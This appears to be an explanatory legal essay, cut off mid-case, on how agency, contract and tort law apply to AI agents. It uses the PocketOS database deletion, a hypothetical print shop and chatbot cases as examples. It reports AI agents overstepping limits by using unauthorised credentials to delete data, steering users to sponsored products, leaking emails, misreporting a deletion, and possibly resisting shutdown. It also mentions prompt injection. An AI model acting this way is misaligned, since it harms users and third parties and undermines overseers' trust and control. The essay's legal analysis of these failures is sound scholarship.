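# Which existing legal categories fit AI agents acting on a user's behalf

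## What must the law decide when an AI agent acts for someone?

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that plans tasks and uses tools to carry them out on someone's instructions. A chatbot can tell its user which flights are cheap, but an AI agent can also buy the ticket. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a holiday. The agent chooses a destination, looks for rooms within the budget, books flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes.

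When a human travel agent does all this, old and fairly settled rules determine who owes the airline the fare and who is responsible for a wrong booking. There are no such rules specifically for software, and courts have decided few cases, so lawyers borrow from law made for other purposes. The main candidates are agency (the law of people who act for others), employment, product liability and trusts, which would assign responsibility differently.

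### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by a company of the same name, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

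Cursor was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the software kept separate from the live one, when a login failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an access token (a string that works as a password between programs) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. With one command, Cursor deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

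Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and emergency work, rather than the three months of lost reservations that Crane feared when he wrote his post.

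The dispute over blame is more useful here than the damage. Crane faulted Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for running a destructive command without asking for confirmation. Railway has since added a 48-hour undo for deletions of this kind. Crane also wrote that every Railway token carried unlimited permissions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the set-up screens made the broadest one the easiest to get. A court would care which of them is right, because it bears on whether PocketOS was careless with its own tokens. American Legal Blogger's legal commentary *The AI Didn't Go Rogue* (2026) pointed to the responsibility of whoever had set up Cursor without requiring a person to approve irreversible commands. Crane consulted lawyers and left the question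 of Anthropic's part to a later post.

When Crane asked for an explanation, Cursor produced a list of the safety rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns, without really understanding consequences. But even an accurate confession would not have given the rental firms anyone to bill.

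### Who is involved, and why the AI agent cannot pay

Four roles recur in cases like this one. The **developer**, here Anthropic, trains the model that the AI agent runs on. The **provider**, here Cursor, offers the agent and runs it for customers. The **user**, here PocketOS, is the person or business that instructs the agent and for whose benefit it acts. A **third party** is anyone else the agent's actions affect, here the rental firms, their customers at the counter, and arguably Railway.

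One company may fill two of these roles, since several developers sell AI agents that run on their own models. Supply chains can also be longer. *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English technology lawyers, also distinguishes suppliers of training data and companies that host the system. Statutes divide the roles differently. The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes, which would include PocketOS. A "provider" under the Act can be the company that built the model.

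An AI agent cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. *Should AI be given legal personality?*, a note by the British law firm Burges Salmon, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations: to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Non-humans can have it, including companies, a river in New Zealand and temples in India, but no legal system relevant here has extended it to software. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that an AI agent cannot appear in court or pay damages, and the Law Commission traces many of the legal problems around AI partly to its lack of legal personality.

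Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee as the fourth and counts related bills in twelve states. Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments) forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and also in bodies of water, land and astronomical objects.

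Legal personhood for AI agents would not obviously help victims. They could not collect a judgment from an agent with no money, so lawmakers would also have to arrange for it to hold some. The Law Commission acknowledges that difficulty, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, along with the danger that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields" to avoid responsibility themselves. California has barred a simpler way of shifting blame to AI. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule does not settle which of the people and companies involved should pay.

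### Ada's paper

PocketOS involves four companies besides the rental firms, and some of the facts are disputed, so an invented case is easier to work with.

Ada runs a print shop. She subscribes to an AI agent from a provider, and the agent runs on a model from a separate developer. The agent can access the shop's files, email and payment account. Ada tells it to buy up to $2,000 worth of paper. The next three examples each describe a separate way this might go wrong.

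In **Event A**, the AI agent exceeds Ada's limit by ordering $18,000 of paper from a seller that takes no returns. The order does not mention the limit.

This is a problem of *contract*, an agreement that courts will enforce. Someone who breaks a contract generally owes the other side the value of what they promised, even if they were honest and careful. But a contract normally binds only the people who made it or for whom someone made it, and it is hard to say whether Ada made this one. She agreed to spend $2,000, but the seller received an ordinary-looking order from a real business. If the order binds Ada, she owes $16,000 more than she approved. Otherwise the seller has no buyer, because the AI agent cannot be one.

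The law must first decide **whom the deal binds**. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the answer to depend on how much authority the user actually gave the AI agent, what the set-up led the seller to believe, and whether the agent's workflow included a confirmation step. The firm adds that American law has not settled any of this. The UK Taskforce's statement excludes the formation of contracts by AI from its scope. Whether Ada can pass the loss on to the provider is a separate dispute under a different contract, the terms she accepted when she subscribed.

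In **Event B**, the AI agent runs into an error on a supplier's system while placing an order. To clear the error, the agent uses a login it finds in an old file on the shop's computer and deletes the supplier's order records. The supplier loses $60,000.

This hypothetical deliberately resembles the PocketOS case, except that the main victim is an outsider who never chose to use an AI agent and never agreed to anything with the company that runs it. Real cases of this kind have begun to appear. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. In a much more serious case, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

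**Who pays for harm to third parties** is mainly a matter for *tort*, the law of civil wrongs that people can commit against each other even without a contract. Three kinds of tort liability matter for the supplier.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The supplier would have to show that someone owed it a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable loss. It could accuse Ada, who left a working login where the agent could find it; the provider, which let its AI agent use logins it found without asking; or the developer, which trained a model that would do this.

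Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. If everybody was careful and the records still vanished, the supplier bears its own $60,000 loss under negligence, whereas strict liability shifts the loss to whichever party the rule makes liable.

*Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relation between them. The standard case is an employer whose driver runs someone over while making deliveries. The employer can be liable without having done anything wrong, but only if the driver did.

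The supplier's liability is uncertain, though lawyers have made informed guesses. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker summarises the UK statement, having served on its expert group. On the statement's view of English law, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is a company that builds a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable for uses it could not foresee. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person and so cannot commit the wrong for which someone else would answer.

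In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The supplier would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has hardly agreed on what careful practice is. Anat Lior, another law professor, was more hopeful about proof. Lior argued that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. The same might be true of a program that searches for an old login and deletes a stranger's files, though the supplier must still work out who was at fault. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility. This nearly reverses the order of exposure in the UK statement, but the two do not strictly conflict,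 because the statement is a prediction of who would pay rather than a view on who should.

The kind of loss is a further obstacle, because courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for *pure economic loss*, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. The deletion injured nobody and broke no physical object, and it is debatable whether deleted records count as damaged property.

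In **Event C (the commission)**, the AI agent keeps to the $2,000 limit and the right paper arrives on time. But the agent has favoured a seller that pays the provider a commission, and Ada has spent $300 more than she needed to.

Here the contract with the seller is sound, no outsider has lost anything, and Ada may never notice her loss. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping AI agent prefer retailers that share revenue. A $300 loss is small for one print shop, but a provider with 100,000 customers in Ada's position would cost them $30 million in total.

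Ada did not get loyal service in Event C. A human buyer who secretly took commissions from sellers would breach a *fiduciary duty*, a duty to act loyally in another's interest and not in one's own. An AI agent cannot owe duties, so the law must decide **who, if anyone, owes the user loyalty** in its place. The provider is the obvious candidate because it took the money. But it may have promised Ada only software that buys paper, and a software vendor does not ordinarily have to put its customers' interests ahead of its own.

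A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to another. It may be fair to hold Ada to an order her AI agent placed in the shop's name, but much less fair to charge her $60,000 for a deletion she could not have predicted. A provider could have excellent controls against stray logins and still betray its customers' trust for money. Each of the four bodies of law likewise answers some of these questions better than others, because judges and legislators developed it for a particular relationship and a particular kind of problem.

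| Body of law | Relationship it grew up around | Question it was built to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A person who acts for another, such as a broker or buyer | When do one person's dealings bind another, and what do the two owe each other? |
| Employment | A business and its workers | When must the business pay for wrongs that its workers commit on the job? |
| Product liability | A maker of goods and the people whom the goods injure | When must the maker pay for harm from a defective product? |
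| Trusts | A person who holds property for someone else's benefit | What stops the person in control of the property from using it for their own ends? |

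## Is an AI agent an agent in the legal sense?

Under current American law, an AI agent is almost certainly not a legal agent, though scholars have argued for decades about whether it should be. In computer science, an agent is "just something that acts", as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig put it in the standard textbook on AI. In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, under that principal's control, as a broker or a company's buyer does. If an AI agent were a legal agent, existing agency law would determine when the orders it places bind the user and what it owes the user.

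### The definition, applied to Ada

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. A Restatement summarises American common law, the law that judges make case by case. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons, in which the principal shows that it wants the other person to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other person agrees. Because the relationship is fiduciary, the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

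Ada's side of the agreement is clear, because she asked for paper, set a limit and handed over access to the payment account. A human buyer who received the same message would know they had the job.

The other half of the definition, the agent's assent, is missing. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that people build and run software without asking for its consent. An AI agent's reply that it will order the paper does not fill the gap, even though the definition only requires the legal agent to *manifest* assent through outward signs. Assent matters in law because the person who gives it takes on obligations, and the AI agent's reply creates none because there is no one who could owe them.

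Acting on Ada's behalf looks like the easiest element to satisfy, since the AI agent buys in the shop's name, with the shop's money, for the shop's use, but the commission in Event C makes this less clear. Desai and Riedl cite OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which ranks instructions from the platform and from the developer building on it above the user's. In one of its examples, a model declines to discuss a competitor's product. They conclude that an AI agent that behaved this way would legally be acting for the company that deployed it, not for the user.

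Control is a matter of degree. A principal need not supervise every step, but must be able to assess the work, give further instructions and end the relationship. Ada can do all of this, but she cannot read the provider's hidden instructions or change how the developer trained the model. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe control as spread across the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application's developer, the suppliers of its tools and the user. Human buyers also have habits that their clients cannot see or change, but an outside company cannot change those habits overnight in the middle of a job, as it can with an AI agent.

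Even if an AI agent passed all these tests, it would not qualify as a legal agent because it is not a "person". The Restatement's list of persons covers individuals, organisations with legal capacity, governments, and any other entity that has the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Because the last category is open-ended, a state could make AI agents eligible as legal agents by giving them legal capacity, without changing agency law. Utah and the other states that have legislated against AI personhood have ruled this out for now.

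The Restatement's commentary on section 1.04 also states that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent. The next sentence, which Kolt (2026) quotes in full in *Governing AI Agents*, is "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a tool. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's chief drafter, compared such programs in the same year to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. On this view, an order that Ada's AI agent sends is Ada's order, though it is not yet clear how far a court would hold her to it.

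### The scholars who disagreed

Kolt finds two weak points in the commentary. First, the words "at present" leave room for a different rule once the technology changes. Second, the drafters cited only one article in support, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and did not mention earlier work that took the opposite view. John Fischer, for instance, had argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Kolt also considers Sommer's description of a machine that merely responds to its programming and inputs to be out of date.

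The fullest case for treating software as a legal agent is Samir Chopra and Laurence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Lawrence Solum had asked in 1992 whether an AI could be a legal person, but the current debate largely starts from this book. Chopra and White suggested that programs could be "constructive agents", meaning that the law would treat them as agents for a particular purpose although, strictly, they are not. They also saw agency as a spectrum, so the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

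Their view is attractive because agency law already has rules for intermediaries who use their own judgment and make mistakes. Matthew Scherer, a later supporter, noted that the law fully anticipates that a legal agent will sometimes do the opposite of what the principal said. The tool theory does not, because it treats an AI agent like a fax machine, which would not turn an order for $2,000 of paper into one for $18,000.

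Simon Chesterman wrote in 2021 that agency law stops being useful at the point where AI becomes most autonomous. A principal is not liable for acts outside the legal agent's actual or apparent authority, meaning the power the principal gave or led others to believe it had given. If a human agent buying for a principal exceeds that authority, the seller can claim against the agent, but if an AI agent does so, the seller has nobody to claim against. This seems to me a more serious problem for Chopra and White than the missing consent, because a court can deem consent to exist but cannot supply the money an AI agent would need to compensate the seller.

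One possible answer is legal personality. Chopra and White wrote that as such systems come to hold more executive power, nothing would be gained by "continuing to deny them legal personality". Desai and Riedl share the Law Commission's worry that companies would use legal personality to avoid responsibility. Air Canada has already tried to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to give. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

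### What a legal agent owes

Suppose that Ada had hired a human buyer instead. The buyer would owe her several duties, of which these four matter most here.

| Duty | What it requires | How Ada's buyer might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit; take no secret profit; do not help the other side or misuse the principal's property and information | Choosing a seller that pays the buyer a commission |
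| Care | Show the competence and diligence usual among people who do such work, and more if one has special skills | Failing to notice that the seller takes no returns |
| Obedience | Stay within one's authority and follow lawful instructions, reading them as the principal would reasonably want | Spending $18,000 |
| Disclosure | Pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that bear on the work | Keeping quiet about a cheaper seller |

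An agent who must obey instructions still has considerable room for judgment. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, calls it urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. The employer never mentioned price, so the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx. The test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the instruction covered that choice.

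The law enforces these duties mostly with money. In *AI Agents and the Law*, a shorter companion piece, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an assistant who may spend up to $100 on delivery but spends $150, and so owes the principal the extra $50. In another example, a buyer gets goods for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. This breaches the duty of loyalty, and a court can take the profit away. Disloyal legal agents can also lose pay they have already earned, owe punitive damages or, in bad cases, face prosecution. The principal, in turn, must reimburse authorised spending and cover legal costs arising from authorised acts.

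All this means the principal doesn't have to watch the agent as closely. Ada could never check every quote her buyer received, but she knows the buyer has money and a reputation to lose.

### Old problems without the old remedies

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law to analyze AI agents but does not claim that they are legal agents. Kolt also draws on what economists call the principal-agent problem, the risk that whoever is given work will not do it as the person who delegated it would wish. Kolt first asks which parts of this problem remain when software does the work.

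Unequal information is still a problem when the agent is an AI. Users know little about what an AI agent can do before they try it, and often cannot tell afterwards whether it did the job well. The duty of disclosure is meant to help, but it covers facts that the legal agent knows or should know, and scientists have not settled what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

AI agents also have discretion in how they carry out instructions. Kolt borrows a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, whom to sell to, or which marketing methods are not allowed. Ada's request for paper leaves less open, but the agent still has to decide how to handle returns, which she didn't mention.

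Loyalty is the least straightforward of the three. Self-interest is the main source of trouble with human agents, but Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like it. Still, profit-seeking companies build AI agents, and even without self-interest an agent may use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Kolt also sees a problem with delegation, because a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, whereas even early AI agents could create further AI agents to help with a task.

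Kolt then goes through the usual remedies and doubts each of them.

*Incentives* work on people because people want things. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observed that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. A developer could build in a concern for money, but Matthew Oliver noted that this would create the very conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Incentives also would not fix the many failures of AI agents that come from incompetence.

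*Monitoring* is difficult when the work is very fast or hard to judge. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Researchers are working on using other AI agents as monitors, but those agents could have the same faults as the ones they monitor.

*Enforcement* against a human agent means dismissal, penalties or disgrace. A user can switch an AI agent off, though this can harm a business that depends on it, and Kolt takes seriously the possibility that some systems might resist being switched off. Fines, prison and shame would not obviously deter software.

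These are good reasons to doubt that the law can discipline an AI agent directly, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it can discipline Cursor or Anthropic, which have money and reputations like any other company. Kolt likewise proposes clearer liability rules for the people who design, operate and use AI agents, and more visibility into what the systems do. Kolt also wants AI agents to consider interests beyond their users' own.

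### The case for giving up the category

Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot fill the role of a legal agent. They first argue that agency is a relationship between two parties, and that no such pair exists here because too many companies shape what an AI agent does. Strangers can shape it too. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in a web page or an email, and the AI agent treats it as an instruction. A dishonest seller might bribe Ada's human buyer, but could not change the buyer's orders by hiding a sentence in a catalogue.

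I doubt this argument succeeds as it stands. Human agency also involves firms, intermediaries and subagents, and the law treats each link in the chain as its own pair, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. It could do the same here, with Ada and the provider as one pair and the AI agent as the provider's tool. An earlier, anonymous draft of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, came close to saying so. According to the draft, an AI agent cannot be the provider's subagent because a subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of whoever appointed it. That leaves the provider as the only plausible legal agent, with full responsibility for whatever the AI agent does. Whether providers have agreed to any such role is a separate question.

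The second argument is that AI agents cannot perform the duties, and here the authors collect a good deal of evidence.

In a 2026 study relevant to loyalty, Addison Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, which is roughly what happens in Event C. Also in 2026, Natalie Shapira and colleagues documented an AI agent that disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, to someone who was not its owner but said the matter was urgent.

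On disclosure, another AI agent in Shapira's study told a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. AI agents are also bad at giving estimates. The computing used for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, so a user who pays by usage cannot know the price in advance.

The duty of care is also hard to apply to AI agents because courts lack an established standard of competence for them. Shapira and colleagues describe an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. That error is obvious without a professional standard, but closer cases require one. Courts judge a surgeon or a broker by what competent colleagues would have done, and they can draw on licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. AI agents have benchmarks, which rank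 models against each other but do not define an acceptable level of performance.

As for obedience, AI agents miss instructions they should follow, especially when a task is long or has many constraints, and they follow some they should refuse. They also struggle to verify who is giving the instructions. In one of Shapira's cases, someone obtained an administrator's access just by using a false display name.

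This list is damning, though Cheong and colleagues say some of it will date quickly. It also proves less about the legal category than they suggest. Human agents often break these duties, and a dishonest broker is still legally an agent, because the duties follow from being an agent and performing them well is not a condition of becoming one. The evidence does show that users are making a mistake if they rely on an AI agent as they would on a trustworthy human buyer.

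The third argument, about deterrence, is the strongest. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so holding it liable would not deter it. The authors also expect problems with holding the companies behind it liable, because without internal logs an outsider cannot tell whether a harmful act resulted from too little testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off against some greater danger. They also doubt that the rule making employers pay for their workers' wrongs would fit. They therefore want better logs, and legal presumptions that favour whichever side lacks the evidence.

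They would also have companies state plainly that their AI agents are not fiduciaries and owe users no loyalty. This disclosure would be honest and would help Ada decide how far to trust the product, but it would also make it harder for her to argue later that the provider had promised her loyalty.

### Engineering in place of fear

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, agree that software cannot consent and does not fear penalties, but they are more optimistic about applying agency law to it. They argue that agency law is best read as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can satisfy using different methods from those the law uses to manage people.

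Their main example is the *application programming interface*, or API, a fixed format in which one program can make requests of another. To place an order through a shop's API, an AI agent has to supply a product number, an address, payment details and credentials that prove whose account it is using. The shop's system verifies these, checks with a payment company's system that the money is available, and returns either a confirmation or an error. Because no purchase can happen without the seller's cooperation, sellers could also demand to know whom the AI agent is acting for and how much it may spend. A request that lacks the required information fails immediately, whereas a human buyer can lie about such things and face a lawsuit only later. This is why Desai and Riedl call the technical constraints arguably stronger than legal discipline. In Event A, a payment account that refused anything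 over $2,000 would have stopped the order without anyone having to apply agency law.

Their other tool is *value alignment*, training that makes a model more likely to give acceptable responses. Developers first train the model on examples of preferred answers, then score its outputs and adjust it towards the better ones. They usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl argue that these aims leave out loyalty. An AI agent with a $450 limit that buys a phonograph for $350 has been helpful, even if an identical one was on sale for $300 and the provider earned a commission on the $350 one. Desai and Riedl want developers to add loyalty to these aims, along with disclosure of whom the AI agent is acting for.

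The PocketOS case gives mixed support to the argument about APIs. Railway's interface checked Cursor's credentials and deleted the database because the token was genuine and the command was correctly formatted. Such a check establishes that the caller has a valid token, but not that the token's owner would approve of the command. Desai and Riedl also concede that some AI agents now avoid some of the limits of APIs by using a computer's screen and keyboard or typing commands straight into its operating system. However, Railway's 48-hour undo now protects its other customers too, which a judgment against one careless employee would hardly have done.

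Engineering can replace legal discipline only if someone chooses to do the engineering. Railway had good reason to fix its deletion command, since customers were alarmed and the fix cost it no revenue. The provider in Event C has no such reason to train its AI agent to be loyal, because it is paid for each disloyal purchase.

### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, combines the two approaches. It proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without making them legal persons, and that developers design them to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. The proposal addresses the danger of "AI henchmen", which serve their users faithfully and will break the law to do it. Agency law sets a similar limit, since a legal agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions.

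A legal duty can serve as an instruction as well as a deterrent, so the deterrence objection does not defeat the proposal even if an AI agent has nothing to lose. Cheong and colleagues observe that with AI agents a legal duty becomes a design specification, which somebody has to work out and build in beforehand. They count this as a reason why agency law does not carry over, but law-following AI is meant to work this way. Under a rule against entering other people's computers without permission, developers would have to train their models not to use a login that nobody gave them, and a model trained this way would not need the threat of a penalty to comply.

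The proposal might also remove the obstacle that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce saw to vicarious liability for AI. If AI agents had legal duties, they could breach them, and a court could then hold someone else responsible for the breach.

The proposal does without deterrence for the AI agent but still depends on it for the company that develops the agent. Safety training already aims at something like lawful behaviour, and Cheong and colleagues cite studies in which users got around it at fairly low cost. Better training is expensive and may make a product less likely to do what customers ask, so developers will need a reason to pay for it. The risk of losing lawsuits, customers and money gives them one. The proposal also does not compensate anyone for their losses. The supplier in Event B could say that Ada's AI agent had broken the law, but would still have to find a person or a company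 to pay the $60,000.

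## Is the user bound by the deals an AI agent makes?

The paper seller in Event A can claim its $18,000 without showing that Ada's AI agent is a legal agent. The seller can argue that the AI agent is a tool, so whatever the AI agent sends counts as Ada's own statement, or it can apply agency law's rules on authority by analogy. American statutes take the tool view, but their drafters wanted to make electronic contracts valid and left almost everything else to ordinary contract law.

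### The order as Ada's own statement

The main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model text from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person checking each step. The drafters' comments make clear that they meant a machine, not a legal agent. They wrote that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool "has no independent volition of its own".

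Under section 14, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs did or saw the terms. A contract can also be formed between a program and a person. Ada therefore cannot escape the order just because she never looked at it. Contract law normally requires some intention from both sides, and the drafters found it in the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, such as when a computer orders goods in response to inventory data.

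The computer in that example stays within its programmed parameters, whereas Ada's AI agent ignored the one parameter she cared about. The drafters mostly had in mind software that follows its instructions, but they also foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly. Section 9 also treats whose record it is separately from what effect the record has, which depends on the circumstances and on other law. So even if the order counts as Ada's, she might still be able to cancel it.

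The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), settles even less. A contract is not invalid merely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves open whether the agent's action is attributable to Ada, which is what she and the seller would be arguing about. It also has no error rule for such a case, and it lets states apply UETA in its place.

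Section 10 of UETA has a rule on errors, but it gives Ada less protection from her AI agent's mistakes than from her own. Suppose she had done her own shopping on a seller's automated website and typed 180 boxes instead of 20. If the site gave her no chance to catch the error, for instance with a confirmation screen, she could cancel, provided she told the seller promptly, sent the paper back and had not used any of it. The seller could not remove this right in its terms. But the right covers only an individual's own error when dealing with someone else's program. If Ada's AI agent makes the error, the outcome depends on any error-checking procedure the parties agreed to use, and otherwise on the general law of mistake.

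In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a newer text with AI in mind, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. UNCITRAL's Model Law covers unpredictable systems as well as those that always give the same output for the same input. Here too, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome surprised that person.

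Article 8, which countries may leave out, comes closest to a rule written for Event A. It would prevent the seller from relying on the order only if Ada could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as more people learn that AI agents overspend, because users will find it harder to argue that the overspending was unforeseeable.

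### Authority by analogy

Ada's $2,000 limit has no obvious place in the tool theory, but a court applying the rules of authority would look at it first. Of those rules, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz singles out actual authority, apparent authority and ratification as relevant to AI agents.

*Actual authority* is the power Ada gave the AI agent. Her instruction expressly authorized spending up to $2,000. Conduct can also imply authority. If the agent had spent $2,300 in March and $2,600 in April, and Ada had paid both times without comment, the seller could argue that her limit had become a rough guide. That argument would be much harder to make for $18,000.

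*Apparent authority* protects a seller who reasonably believes that the buyer's representative may make the deal, as long as the belief comes from something the principal said or did. The AI agent's own assurance that it may spend $18,000 would not count. But Ada connected the agent to the shop's email and payment account, and suppliers normally accept orders from such an address without question. A principal cannot rely on a private limit against someone who had no reason to suspect it.

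The doctrine fits awkwardly if the seller does not know that software wrote the email, because the seller then thinks it is dealing with Ada and has no belief about anyone's authority. A court would probably apply the tool theory instead, or the ordinary rule that contracts depend on how words and conduct reasonably appear to the other side.

*Ratification* happens after the deal is made. Suppose the paper arrives, and Ada reads the invoice, decides to keep the paper and starts printing. By knowingly accepting the benefit, she adopts the whole deal, so she cannot ratify $2,000 worth and reject the rest. If she opened a few boxes before learning how much the AI agent had ordered, she has a good argument that she did not ratify the deal. Her safest course is to object as soon as she sees the invoice and leave the other boxes shut.

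### What Air Canada had to pay for

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the software acted for the seller. While booking a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, but Moffatt did not open it. The airline refused the refund. Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, and the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

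The tribunal rejected the "separate legal entity" argument and also held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports, and a customer did not have to check one part of the website against another. Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* records that Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because the airline never filed the relevant ones.

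American legislators now use the decision as a reference point. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in several states that would make companies liable for losses from misleading customer-service chatbots. As a precedent on contracts, though, the decision is fairly weak. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. More importantly, the award was for *negligent misrepresentation*, the tort of carelessly giving false information on which someone relies. Air Canada was liable because it had been careless, so *Moffatt* does not settle whether a careful user must honour an order she never wanted.

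### Ether at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is closer to Event A, because programs made the contracts on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the offers that kept the market active. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in this program, which could no longer read prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new offers. Over the next six days the list of offers dwindled. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as at risk of being unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

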